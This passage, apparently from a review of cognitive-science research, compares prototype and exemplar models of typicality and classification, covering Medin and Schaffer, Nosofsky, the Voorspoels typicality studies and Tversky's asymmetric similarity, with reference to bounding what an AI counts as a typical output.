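The last term is the same for every candidate, so the two models would rank all candidates identically if similarity were a constant minus the squared distance. A Gaussian with a small $c$ is close to this form. According to *How do we generalize?* (2021), the exponential relation makes the two models' predictions differ in most circumstances.

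Changing the sensitivity $c$ can also change the order of typicality scores in an exemplar model, whereas in a prototype model it changes the scores but never their order, because items nearer the average always score higher. Anyone who wants to use summed similarity as a standard for what is ordinary therefore has to estimate $c$ from human judgments, since it can't be derived from the positions of the instances.

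The choice of model matters most for categories with two clusters. An AI that made the shoe with the highest prototype score would make something halfway between a sandal and a boot, which resembles no shoe in its training data. A cut-off on the prototype score has a similar problem, because a model that accepts all four instances must also accept everything from 1 to 9, including the empty middle. With $c = 1$, an exemplar model with a cut-off of 0.5 is closer to a conservative concept, because it accepts roughly 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 and leaves out the middle.

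Human judgments don't clearly favour the exemplar model here. In Rips and Collins's experiment with the heights of schoolchildren and their fathers, the typicality judgments followed the pattern a prototype model predicts, and only the membership judgments looked like summed similarity.

Averaging also discards information about which properties go together. Suppose one category contains small light hammers and large heavy ones, at (1, 1) and (9, 9), and another contains small heavy hammers and large light ones, at (1, 9) and (9, 1). Both categories average to (5, 5), so a prototype model with equal weights can't distinguish them. An exemplar model can, because it compares a hammer with each stored member. Using city-block distance, with $c$ and both weights set to 1, a small light hammer has a summed similarity of about 1 to the first category and less than 0.001 to the second.

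### The separate rule for classification

Deciding which category a thing belongs to is a different task from judging how typical it is, and exemplar models use a different formula for it. Relative similarity is the summed similarity to one category divided by the summed similarity to all the categories compared:

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} N_j\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{K}\sum_{k \in K} N_k\,s_{ik}}.$$

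$P(A \mid i)$ is the probability that a person puts $i$ in category $A$, and $N_j$ is how often the person saw instance $j$ during learning.

The rule comes from the context model in Medin and Schaffer's *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (1978). Their stimuli varied on four properties: color (red or blue), shape (triangle or circle), size (large or small), and number of figures (one or two). Each property on which two stimuli differ multiplies their similarity by a number between 0 and 1. If that number is $s$ for every property, two stimuli that differ on $m$ properties have a similarity of $s^m$.

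In one of their examples, category A contains 1110 and 1010, category B contains 0001 and 1100, and the new stimulus is 1101. Suppose for simplicity that the person remembers every property and that $s$ is ½. The new stimulus differs from the members of A on two and three properties, so its summed similarity to A is ¼ + ⅛ = 0.375. It differs from the members of B on two properties and one property, so its summed similarity to B is ¼ + ½ = 0.75. The probability that the person chooses B is therefore 0.75 / 1.125, or two thirds.

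Multiplying across properties makes a close match and a poor one add up to more than two middling matches. A stimulus that differs from one member of a category on one property and from another member on three has a summed similarity of $s + s^3$. If it differs from both on two properties, the sum is $2s^2$, which is smaller by $s(1-s)^2$. The total number of shared properties is the same in both cases, so Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance scores, which count shared attributes, would be equal for the two stimuli.

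A single severe difference can also outweigh any number of matches. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but nobody takes for one. A burrito that contains poison should also be judged very dissimilar to ordinary burritos, and it would be in a model where that one difference brings similarity close to zero.

Nosofsky's generalized context model extends this idea from two-valued properties to positions in a space. With city-block distance, the exponential of a sum of differences is a product of exponentials, one for each dimension, so the multiplication rule follows from the distance formula. Medin and Schaffer thought of a new thing as a cue that calls up similar memories, and their formula describes how likely each memory is to come up. They did not claim that people compare the new thing with everything they remember.

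Adding a second category to the line of shoes, two pairs of fishing waders at 12 and 13, shows how relative similarity departs from typicality. With $c = 1$ and each instance seen once, relative similarity to the original category is 0.99 for the shoe at 5 and 0.95 for the boot at 9, which is nearer the waders. The shoe at 5 is therefore safer to assign to the original category, even though its summed similarity to that category is ten times lower. Relative similarity depends only on how a candidate's similarities to the categories compare, so a candidate can score well while lying far from every known instance.

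Nosofsky found a conflict between people's typicality and classification judgments in data from a 1982 experiment by Bourne. People learned a concept based on two critical values, such as red and square. Shapes with exactly one of these values, such as red circles, always belonged to the concept, and shapes with neither never did. In one condition, red squares belonged three quarters of the time. People in that condition chose red squares as the better example of the concept in 71% of comparisons with shapes that had one critical value. But by the end of training, they classified red squares as members only 79% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for shapes with one critical value.

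The two formulas account for this. With Nosofsky's fitted values, the summed similarity to the members is about 5.1 for a red square and 4.0 for a red circle. Red squares appeared as members more often than any other combination, and they differ from each of the others in only one critical respect. But a quarter of the red squares were nonmembers, and these exact matches lower the relative similarity. A weakness of the fit is that Nosofsky needed a distance of 1.34 between a critical value and a noncritical one for the typicality choices, but 2.87 for a timed classification test, which bears on whether one fixed space can serve for every judgment. The conditions of the two tests differed, and Nosofsky thought that might explain the gap.

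### Several prototypes, and density

Both models are hard to believe in their extreme forms. An extreme exemplar model requires people to remember every fruit they have ever seen, and an extreme prototype model requires them to average a litchi, a banana and a pumpkin into a single representation. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) points out that the models can be seen as differing only in how many points represent a category, which leaves room for models that use an intermediate number.

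One of these is the varying abstraction model, which Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms describe in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*. It divides a category's instances into groups, averages each group and adds up the candidate's similarities to the averages. A single group gives the prototype model, and a group for each instance gives the exemplar model. Four instances can be grouped in 15 ways. If the sandals form one group and the boots another, the averages lie at 1.5 and 8.5. With $c = 1$, candidates at 1.5, 2 and 5 score 1.00, 0.61 and 0.06. Of these, the most typical is the one between the two sandals, where no instance lies, but the one in the empty middle still scores very low.

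The result depends on the grouping. Pairing 1 with 9 and 2 with 8 puts both averages at 5 and produces the half-sandal again. Vanpaemel and colleagues try every grouping to find the one that best fits people's answers. Other models form their own groups as they learn. *Abstraction and Generalization* discusses several that adjust the number of points to the structure of the category, including SUSTAIN, which stores similar experiences together as clusters.

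In *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*, Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) trained a neural network with 500 adjustable prototypes on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, without labels showing which digit each one was. Images of the digit 1 formed two separate areas in the network's internal space. The learned prototypes spread through both areas, and none were in the gap between them.

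Voorspoels and colleagues relax the prototype model in another way. They keep a single point for each category but place it wherever it best predicts the typicality ratings, instead of at the average. The point can then represent an extreme, such as a very tall tree. This model still couldn't reproduce the exemplar scores for the shoes. The shoes at 2 and 8 have equal scores, so the point would have to be halfway between them, at 5, and a shoe at 5 would then be the most typical.

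Statisticians will recognize the exemplar formula. A kernel density estimate is a standard way to estimate how thickly data lie around a point. It puts a small bump, the kernel, on every observation and adds up the bumps. On a line, an exponential bump has to have a height of $c/2$ for its area to be 1, so the estimate from $n$ instances is

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{c}{2}\,e^{-c|x-x_j|} = \frac{c}{2n}\,T_{\text{exemplar}}(x).$$

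For the four shoes with $c = 1$, the estimated density is 0.17 at 2 and 0.017 at 5. Ashby and Alfonso-Reese showed in *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995) that most popular exemplar models estimate density in this way. Prototype models correspond to assuming that the data follow one distribution of a fixed shape, such as a bell curve, and estimating its centre. *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior* (2020) covers the range between them by varying the number of bumps from one to the number of instances.

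The choice of $c$ matters because $1/c$ is the width of the bumps. With $c = 10$, the shoe at 2 scores 1.00, but a shoe at 1.5, only half a unit from either sandal, scores 0.013, so the category is little more than a list of its instances. With a very small $c$, everything on the line scores nearly 4 and the standard excludes almost nothing.

Under the density reading, frequency also affects the score. An instance that a learner has stored ten times adds ten bumps, so shoes near it become more typical under the formula just because the learner has seen that shoe often. The sum also grows with the size of the category, and dividing by $n$ corrects for that but doesn't remove the effect of repetition.

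### Metric distances and non-metric scores

The distance $d_{ij}$ satisfies all three metric axioms as long as $r$ is at least 1 and every attention weight is greater than zero. A weight of zero breaks the identity axiom because two different things can be at distance zero. The weights must also stay the same across comparisons, because if they change with the context, each context has its own metric and no single metric covers them all.

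Similarity calculated as $e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$ is largest when two things are identical, so it is not itself a distance. It is still symmetric, unlike people's similarity ratings of Mexico and the United States.

A typicality score is a single number for each candidate, so the metric axioms don't apply to it. The score also doesn't have to behave like closeness to one place, since the line of shoes has two good regions.

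Relative similarity can be asymmetric even when every distance is symmetric. Suppose the shoes at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 each have their own name, and people sometimes confuse them. With $c = 1$, the relative similarity of the shoe at 5 to the shoe at 2 is 0.044, while the relative similarity of the shoe at 2 to the shoe at 5 is 0.035. The distance is 3 both ways, but people also confuse the shoe at 2 with its close neighbour at 1, which lowers its relative similarity to the shoe at 5.

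The exemplar sum doesn't need a metric as its input. People could rate how similar a candidate is to each stored instance, and adding those ratings would give a typicality score even if the ratings were asymmetric or broke the triangle inequality. A metric space is still useful when an AI proposes a burrito that nobody has compared with anything. If the AI can place the burrito as a point in the space, it can calculate the distances from it to the stored burritos without more ratings.

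## Which models predict human typicality ratings

Psychologists have compared prototype and exemplar models for decades, but mostly on classification. A conservative concept needs a model that predicts typicality ratings, which fewer studies have tested. Success at classification doesn't guarantee success at predicting typicality, since exemplar models use a different formula for each task. Exemplar models have outperformed prototype models in most direct comparisons on both tasks, but the best predictions of typicality for everyday categories came from a prototype that researchers could place anywhere in the similarity space.

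### Two items that separate the models

Medin and Schaffer designed a test in which the two kinds of model make different predictions about one pair of items. The items were cards showing geometric forms, each described by four digits, one each for colour, shape, size and number.

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

In category A the most common value of every property is 1, so the prototype is 1111, which nobody saw during training. The critical items, 1110 and 1010, differ only in shape, and 1110 has the shape that is more common in A. A prototype model that adds up matches must therefore predict that 1110 is at least as easy to learn as 1010, however much weight each property gets.

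The exemplar model makes the opposite prediction. The card 1010 differs in one property from two other members of A, and no member of B is that close to it. The card 1110 has one such neighbour in A and two in B. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.15, close to the fitted values, relative similarity to A is .95 for 1010 and .80 for 1110.

Thirty-two people went through the nine cards up to 16 times. They made more errors on 1110 than on 1010, averaging 4.9 and 3.3, as the exemplar model predicts. Medin and Schaffer then repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces, and the averages were 5.5 and 4.2. This difference was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task, all of whom also classified 1010 faster than 1110.

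This result counts against models that add up matches, but the models differed much less in overall fit. After training, people classified all 16 possible cards, including seven they had not seen before. The rank correlation between predicted and actual classifications was .81 for the exemplar model and .79 for an additive model that includes prototype models. With faces, the correlations were .92 and .89.

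The models would also predict different typicality ratings, which Medin and Schaffer did not collect. With the same value of 0.15, the summed similarity to category A is 1.31 for 1010 and 1.22 for 1110. Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score, which counts shared properties, is 12 for 1010 and 13 for 1110.

### From classification to choosing the better example

Nosofsky reanalysed a 1977 experiment by Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, in which participants learned to assign descriptions of people to two clubs. Each description gave a person's age, education and marital status. After training, participants rated 28 descriptions for how sure they were of the person's club and how sure they were that they had seen the description before.

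People classified the two club prototypes most confidently, even though neither had appeared in training. They were most confident that they had seen other descriptions, which had appeared often and had one untypical value. Other psychologists had concluded that people must store both particular instances and more abstract information about each club.

Nosofsky showed that stored instances alone could produce both results. The model had one adjustable parameter, the distance that each mismatch adds. Its predictions had a rank correlation of .95 with the classification ratings and .94 with the recognition ratings. A frequent description had a summed similarity of 14.9 to everything stored, compared with 5.5 for a prototype, so it seemed more familiar. But it also resembled more members of the other club, so its predicted chance of being put in the right club was .78, compared with .865 for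 the prototype.

Recognition adds up similarity to the instances of both clubs, so it is not the same as typicality. Nosofsky's paper comes closest to testing typicality in its reanalysis of Bourne's experiment, which used two critical values, such as red and square. Bourne ran five versions, which differed in how often red squares belonged to the concept. The table shows how often people chose a red square over a shape with only one critical value as the better example.

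| Share of red squares that were members | Chose the red square | Exemplar model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 21% |
| 25% | 41% | 38% |
| 50% | 53% | 58% |
| 75% | 71% | 77% |
| 100% | 89% | 88% |

Across all the kinds of pairs, the model accounted for 96.1% of the variance in 20 choice percentages with three fitted parameters, although a strict statistical test rejected it. Nosofsky did not fit a prototype model to these choices, but a simple one, whose prototype combines the most common values, would predict that people always prefer the red square. Red is the most common colour and square is the most common shape among the members in all five versions, even the one where no red square is a member. But people preferred the other shapes when red squares were rarely or never members.

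### The case for prototypes early in learning

The psychologists J. David Smith and John Paul Minda argued that experiments like Medin and Schaffer's favour exemplar models because the categories are small and barely coherent. In the cards above, two members of category A share 2 of the 4 properties on average, while a member of A and a member of B share 1.65, so people may have to memorize the items. Smith and Minda expected people to form prototypes when categories are larger and more coherent, and early in learning. In their 1998 experiment, the prototype model fitted performance much better early on, but the exemplar model fitted better by the end.

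An experiment they published with a colleague in 1997 shows what the dispute is about. Each of two categories had seven members that varied in six properties. One was the prototype, five differed from it in one property, and one was an exception that looked like a member of the other category. A prototype model gave the better fit for eight of the 16 learners. These eight classified the prototypes very accurately but did badly on the exceptions, a combination the standard exemplar model could not produce.

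Defenders of exemplar models replied that people cannot tell similar items apart well at first, which amounts to low sensitivity. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.5 early in training and by 0.1 later, the relative similarity of an exception to its own category rises from .42 to .87. The model therefore predicts that people will usually misclassify the exception early on, because its resemblance to several members of the other category outweighs its perfect match with itself.

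The reply also added a parameter $\gamma$ to the rule for classification. For two categories, the rule becomes

$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{S_A^{\gamma}}{S_A^{\gamma}+S_B^{\gamma}},$$

where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the summed similarities of item $i$ to the two categories. If these are 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of choosing A is .80 when $\gamma = 1$ and .98 when $\gamma = 3$. A learner can then be nearly perfect on prototypes even with low sensitivity. With this change, the exemplar model fitted better for ten of the 16 learners and the prototype model for five, with one tie. But the exemplar model had one more free parameter, and Smith and Minda called that parameter "a prototype in exemplar clothing".

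Much of this dispute does not apply to typicality, because the typicality formula does not include $\gamma$, which affects only the choice between categories. The formula does include sensitivity, which can make the two kinds of model hard to tell apart. When sensitivity is very low and properties have two values, summed similarity ranks items in nearly the same order as a count of shared properties. So if a prototype model fits beginners well, that is weak evidence that they have stored a prototype.

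### Everyday categories

*Prototype and exemplar-based information in natural language categories* (Storms et al., 2000) compared prototype and exemplar predictors of typicality ratings, response times and how often people name an item or a category, using everyday categories. The exemplar predictor did better on typicality.

Voorspoels and colleagues then compared the formulas for summed similarity and similarity to the average in twelve categories, including birds, fruits, tools and professions. Each category had 22 to 30 members, and an "exemplar" was a kind of thing, such as an apple, instead of one particular apple. Twenty-five people rated typicality on a 20-point scale. The researchers used another group's similarity ratings to build a space with two to seven dimensions, then adjusted the attention weights and the sensitivity to maximize the correlation with the typicality ratings.

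The exemplar model predicted the average ratings better than a model based on the category's average did. With two dimensions, it did better in nine of the twelve categories, with five it did better in all twelve, and with each of the other numbers it did better in eleven. The advantage was often small, but it also appeared when the researchers fitted each person's ratings separately. This is partly because a model based on the average must give the same typicality to items equally far from the centre on opposite sides, if both dimensions count equally, and people's ratings did not follow that pattern. Some clusters of quite typical items also lay far from the centre, especially among birds and insects.

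In a further study, Voorspoels and colleagues added the prototype that can sit anywhere in the space. They placed each of eleven categories among its neighbours, in a space of 129 animals or 166 artifacts. The exemplar model again predicted typicality ratings better than the prototype at the category average in nearly every comparison. But when the space had three or more dimensions, the freely placed prototype did better than both in all eleven categories.

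In most categories the best position for the prototype was away from the average, further from the neighbouring categories, as if the best bird were even less like a fish or a mammal than ordinary birds are. Voorspoels and colleagues call such a prototype a caricature. They note that their exemplar model did not use the information about neighbouring categories in the space, and that adding it might restore the exemplar model's lead.

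The freely placed prototype can also fit chance patterns in the data more easily, although all three models had the same number of free parameters. If the prototype is very far away, an item's distance from it is almost a weighted sum of the item's coordinates, so the model can do at least about as well as an ordinary linear regression. With 25 items, a regression fitted to random ratings would typically reach a correlation of about .65 in ten dimensions but only about .35 in three, so the model's success in three dimensions is harder to attribute to chance. A stronger test would fit the prototype to some members of a category and predict the ratings of others.

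Although these models differ only modestly in fit, the choice between them matters for an AI that makes things. If the best-fitting point lies beyond all the real members of a category, the score keeps rising as a candidate moves past the most typical real member towards that point, so an AI that maximised the score would produce a caricature. Summed similarity falls as a candidate moves away from the known instances, so it could be the safer limit even where it fits the ratings less well.

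### Rocks

With everyday words, researchers don't know which instances a person has seen. Experiments with rocks avoid this problem because most students know little about rocks and experimenters can control the training. Rocks are also more complex than coloured shapes. *A Formal Psychological Model of Classification Applied to Natural-Science Category Learning* describes an eight-dimensional space that accounts well for novices' judgments of rock pictures.

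A single prototype represents the scientific rock categories poorly. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found in *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* that igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary rocks form disorganized, scattered groups in psychological space. The average of such a group may resemble few of its members. Geologists sort rocks by how they formed, which needn't show in their appearance.

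Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel varied which rocks novices studied, then tested the novices on both studied and new rocks (*Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*). An exemplar model with few free parameters accounted well for their classifications. Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues then used the model to search for the best training examples, with mixed results (*Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars*).

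*Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar, 2020; longer version published in 2022) provides the most direct comparison of the two models. The exemplar model predicted people's classifications better, even under conditions that ought to help a prototype model, such as large categories and a delay before the test. This weakens the argument that exemplar models succeed only with small artificial categories. However, the evidence concerns classification, and a student who can identify a piece of granite may have no settled view of how typical it is.

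### Categories that vary more

How much a category's members vary should affect how far the category extends to new cases. For example, pizzas vary a good deal in size, while quarters hardly vary. The psychologist Lance Rips asked people about a round object three inches across, halfway in size between the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could imagine. They judged it more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza.

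Stewart and Chater tested this in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* with newly learned categories. Each item was a circle with a dot on its edge, and only the dot's position mattered. The positions had a standard deviation of 11° in one category and 28° in the other. After studying eight items from each category, people classified a new dot halfway between the nearest members of the two categories.

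An exemplar model puts the new dot in the narrow category, whose members are closer to it overall. A model that fits a bell curve to each category puts it in the wide one. By a rough calculation, the new dot was about 4 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow category and 2.4 from that of the wide one, which makes the wide category more than fifty times as likely to produce it.

People's choices depended on how they learned the categories. Some saw the items one at a time and others saw them all together, and half of each group received a hint that one category varied more.

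| | Chose the wide category, without the hint | Chose the wide category, with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Items one at a time | 25% | 37% |
| Items all together | 51% | 74% |

People's classifications matched the exemplar model's predictions when the difference in spread was hard to notice, and the bell-curve model's predictions when it was obvious. In another experiment, Stewart and Chater changed the ratio of the two spreads from 1:2 to 1:4, and neither kind of model could explain how people's classifications changed.

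An exemplar model can account for differences in spread if each category has its own sensitivity, high for quarters and low for pizzas. This matters for a conservative concept because a single sensitivity would allow the same error in a coin's diameter as in a pizza's. But these experiments also measured classification. Participants in Rips's study used the difference in spread when classifying objects but ignored it when judging similarity, so typicality ratings may not reflect it.

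### The verdict in each domain, and the remaining variance

The evidence supports different conclusions for different judgments.

| Judgment | Model that predicts it best | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying artificial items after training | Exemplar | Overall fits are often nearly equal |
| Classifying them early in learning | Unclear | An exemplar model with low sensitivity and $\gamma$ can match a prototype model |
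| Choosing the better example of an artificial concept | Exemplar | The reanalysis fitted no prototype model |
| Classifying rocks | Exemplar | No typicality ratings |
| Rating the typicality of everyday things | Freely placed prototype, then exemplar, then average | The model's point was fitted to the ratings it predicted |

Even the best model predicted typicality poorly for tools, which is a particular concern for an AI that makes screwdrivers. In the twelve-category comparison, the correlations for tools never rose above about .6, whichever model and number of dimensions the researchers used, so even the best fit left nearly two thirds of the variance in typicality unexplained. The models did much better for fish, insects and reptiles. Noise in the ratings cannot explain the poor fit for tools, because the average ratings had a reliability of at least .90 in every category, which means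 at most about a tenth of their variance was due to chance.

Individual judgments are harder to predict than averages. Lawrence Barsalou reported in 1987 that two people's typicality ratings usually correlate at .3 to .6, while the same person's ratings on two occasions correlate at about .8. If everyone's ratings combine a shared component with a personal one, even a perfect model of the average would explain only 30% to 60% of the variance in one person's ratings. Much of the remaining variance is stable over time, so it reflects real differences in what people consider typical.

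Some of the unexplained variance may also arise because the models place items in a space. Hampton's *Concepts as Prototypes* cites a 2004 study by Verbeemen and colleagues, which concluded that a non-spatial similarity model fits better than a spatial one for at least some kinds of everyday things. In those cases, changing the prototype or adding more exemplars would solve only part of the problem, because prototype and exemplar models both start from the same spatial distances.

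## Asymmetric similarity and the models that explain it

*Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) found that similarity ratings often depend on the direction of comparison, which a metric distance does not allow. For example, people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. The effect on ratings is small, and later researchers often failed to find it. Tversky's explanation is also equivalent to a metric distance plus a bias for each item, as long as features keep the same weights.

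### Countries in both orders

In a statement of similarity such as "North Korea is similar to China", North Korea is the subject and China is the referent. Tversky noticed that people usually choose the more prominent thing as the referent. They say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a portrait resembles the person, but seldom the reverse.

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested whether ratings follow the same pattern, using 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. One group of Israeli students confirmed which country in each pair was more prominent, and another group chose between two wordings of each comparison. For every pair, most of the second group chose the wording that made the less prominent country the subject, by 66 to 3 in the case of North Korea and China.

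Two more groups of 77 students each then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20. Both groups saw the same pairs, but the order within each pair was reversed for the second group. Tversky and Gati list the average ratings in *Studies of Similarity*, and some of them are below, to about one decimal place.

| More prominent | Less prominent | Similarity of the more prominent to the less prominent | Similarity of the less prominent to the more prominent |
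|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mexico | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| United States | Israel | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| China | North Korea | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| United States | Canada | 17.0 | 17.3 |
| West Germany | Austria | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| Japan | Philippines | 12.4 | 11.9 |

On average, ratings were 0.42 points higher (about 2% of the scale's range) when the more prominent country was the referent. The effect was statistically reliable but small, at about 0.24 times the standard deviation of the students' individual asymmetries. Some pairs, such as West Germany and Austria, showed the opposite asymmetry.

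Ratings of difference are evidence against the explanation that students simply gave higher numbers to sentences that sounded natural. When two groups of 23 rated how different the countries were, their ratings averaged 0.63 points higher with the more prominent country as the subject, the order students had avoided in statements of similarity. Tversky also found asymmetries of about the same standardized size with 16 pairs of geometric figures, where the more prominent figure had a better or richer form.

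### Letters, numbers and colours

Ratings may depend on how people read a sentence as well as on how similar two things seem, so Tversky and Yoav Cohen ran a test without sentences. They flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, one after the other, and 32 people pressed a key to say whether the letters were the same. People knew one of the letters, the standard, in advance. In 19 of the pairs, one letter contained all the lines of the other, as E contains F. People mistakenly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard was the letter with more lines, and on 12.4% when it was the letter with fewer. The standardized effect size is about 0.78, much larger than the effect for countries. Since nobody had to name a letter, a preference for certain names can't explain the result.

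Morse code signals show a similar pattern in data that Rothkopf collected from 598 people in 1957. Tversky compared the two presentation orders for 555 pairs of signals of different lengths. People confused the signals more often when the shorter one came first in 336 pairs, and more often when the longer one came first in 181. This evidence is weaker because neither signal served as a standard, so Tversky had to infer from the asymmetry itself that people treated the first signal as the subject.

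Rosch had already linked asymmetry to prototypes in *Cognitive Reference Points* (1975), proposing that people judge things against reference points such as pure colours, multiples of ten, and vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines. When people filled in the blanks in "___ is virtually ___", they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". The asymmetry also appeared when people answered with a physical distance. Rosch fixed one item at the centre of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a distance that showed how far apart the two felt. They placed it closer when the fixed item was the reference point.

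Rosch attributed asymmetry to the special role of prototypes, whereas Tversky attributed it to relative prominence. Tversky's account, unlike Rosch's, therefore predicts asymmetry between two poor examples, such as two distorted versions of a shape, if one is more prominent than the other.

Confusion data also challenge the identity axiom. Under that axiom, everything is at distance zero from itself, so everything should be equally similar to itself, a requirement psychologists call minimality. In *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, Corter (1987) flashed pairs of letter-like figures on a screen. In one condition, students recognized two copies of a figure as the same on 52% to 89% of trials, depending on the figure. Tversky adds that in some recognition experiments, people identify an object as something else more often than as itself. But these experiments made the items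 hard to see, so they are weak evidence about how a rater judges a burrito they can examine at leisure.

### The contrast model

Tversky's explanation starts from features instead of positions in a space. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that belong to $a$ and $b$, the contrast model gives the similarity of $a$ to $b$ as

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A\cap B) - \alpha f(A-B) - \beta f(B-A).$$

$A \cap B$ contains the features that $a$ and $b$ share, $A-B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms.

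Tversky proved that similarity judgments fit this formula if they satisfy five assumptions. Two are technical requirements that the items be varied enough and that units be consistent across the three terms. The other three are more psychological.

- Matching: similarity depends only on the three sets of features.
- Monotonicity: similarity rises when two things gain shared features or lose distinctive ones. If the features of block letters are their lines, E must be more similar to F than to I.
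- Independence: the combined effect of any two of the sets doesn't depend on the third. Suppose two faces with a shared round outline are more similar than two with a shared sharp one, when the second face in each pair has straight eyebrows. They must still be more similar when the second face in each pair has curved eyebrows instead.

The theorem doesn't identify the features. If a prediction fails, the researcher may have chosen the wrong ones.

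The formula is symmetric when $\alpha = \beta$, so Tversky added the focusing hypothesis, $\alpha > \beta$. Under this hypothesis, people attend more to the subject of a comparison, so the subject's distinctive features lower similarity more than the referent's do. When people judge how similar two things are to each other, neither is the subject, and the model predicts no asymmetry.

Tversky and Gati use the example of a toy train, which is quite similar to a real train because most of its features belong to the real one too. Suppose the toy has four features, the real train has those four and three more, and each feature has a weight of 1. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$,

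$$S(\text{toy},\text{real}) = 4 - 0.8\times 0 - 0.2\times 3 = 3.4,$$

$$S(\text{real},\text{toy}) = 4 - 0.8\times 3 - 0.2\times 0 = 1.6.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the similarity is 2.5 in either direction. The model also allows violations of minimality, since the similarity of a thing to itself is $\theta f(A)$, which is 4 for the toy and 7 for the real train.

Tversky tested the model on 12 vehicles. One group rated the similarity of all 66 pairs, and another listed the features of each vehicle. Similarity correlated at .68 with the number of shared features and at −.36 with the number of distinctive ones, and the two counts together gave a correlation of .72. This rose to .87 when the feature weights reflected how many people had listed each feature. The result is fairly strong because Tversky did not use the similarity ratings to set the weights of individual features.

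The weight people give to shared features can also change with the task. In one experiment, 30 people chose which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 30 others chose which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as more similar, but 70% of the second group chose the two Germanies as more different. If both judgments followed a single distance, the more similar pair would be the less different one. The contrast model can explain the result if people give shared features more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference, because the two Germanies had many shared features and many distinctive ones.

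### When the asymmetry fails to appear

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, set out to extend Tversky's findings but at first could not reproduce the asymmetry in ratings. In their first experiment, 84 students rated the similarity of pairs of animals and pairs of countries on a nine-point scale. An asymmetry proportional to Tversky's would have been about 0.18 points. When students rated only animals and countries, the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both orders. The country pairs averaged 5.48 with the more prominent country as the referent and 5.39 with it as the subject. Aguilar and Medin also found no reliable asymmetry when they mixed in other kinds of things, or when they asked about a single property, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?"

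A study of this size could easily miss such a small effect. The second experiment had 261 students and 30 pairs, such as zebra and skunk, and the similarity ratings were again nearly the same in both orders. The differences were less than a tenth of a point and in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

Some of these students also listed the features that came to mind. When judging similarity, they listed more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent, with averages of 57.1 and 51.1. That supports the focusing hypothesis, but the extra attention to the subject didn't produce an asymmetry in the ratings.

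Prominence was also less clear than in the earlier studies. On average, 70% of Aguilar and Medin's students agreed on which item in a pair was more prominent, and they did not reliably prefer that item as the referent. In Tversky and Gati's study, the item judged more prominent was almost always the preferred referent.

Aguilar and Medin finally found an asymmetry when they had each person rate both orders, one immediately after the other, for the 12 pairs with the clearest differences in prominence. Similarity ratings averaged 4.22 when the more prominent item was the referent and 3.97 when it was the subject. The difference is about 3% of the scale's range, slightly more than Tversky's, and it appeared in nine of the 12 pairs, compared with 15 of 21 for Tversky. But people who see a question followed by its reverse may suspect that their answers should differ.

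In 1996, Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal found a small asymmetry with familiar and unfamiliar countries, even though each person rated only one order. Aguilar and Medin repeated the experiment with the same countries and procedure and found a difference of less than a tenth of a point, which was not reliable.

So people can strongly prefer one wording over the other even when the wording has little effect on their similarity ratings. A symmetric metric would usually lose little accuracy on ratings like these, and Tversky accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts. The letter confusions are harder for a metric to approximate, since an error rate of 17.1% is more than a third higher than one of 12.4%.

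### Crowded regions of a space

In 1978 the psychologist Carol Krumhansl proposed a way to keep the geometry. In the distance-density model, the dissimilarity of $x$ to $y$ depends on how crowded the space is around each of them:

$$d'(x,y) = d(x,y) + \alpha D(x) + \beta D(y).$$

Here $d$ is an ordinary metric distance, and $D(x)$ is the density around $x$, such as the number of other items within a certain radius. The model includes density because people may make finer distinctions where there are many similar things, which would in effect stretch crowded regions.

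Suppose two items are 3 units apart, and one has four close neighbours while the other has one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the dissimilarity is $3 + 2 + 0.2 = 5.2$ when the crowded item is the subject and $3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 4.3$ when it is the referent. Minimality can also fail, since the dissimilarity of $x$ to itself is $(\alpha+\beta)D(x)$.

Krumhansl supported the model by reanalysing earlier data. For example, people confused Morse signals near the crowded centre of the space less often than signals equally far apart near the edge. But items in crowded regions often differ from others in more than density. Corter points out that density is closely related to typicality in the Morse data, and that in a study of digits it correlated at .77 with the number of shared features. Some of the reanalyses also used density values calculated from the same confusions that density was meant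 to explain.

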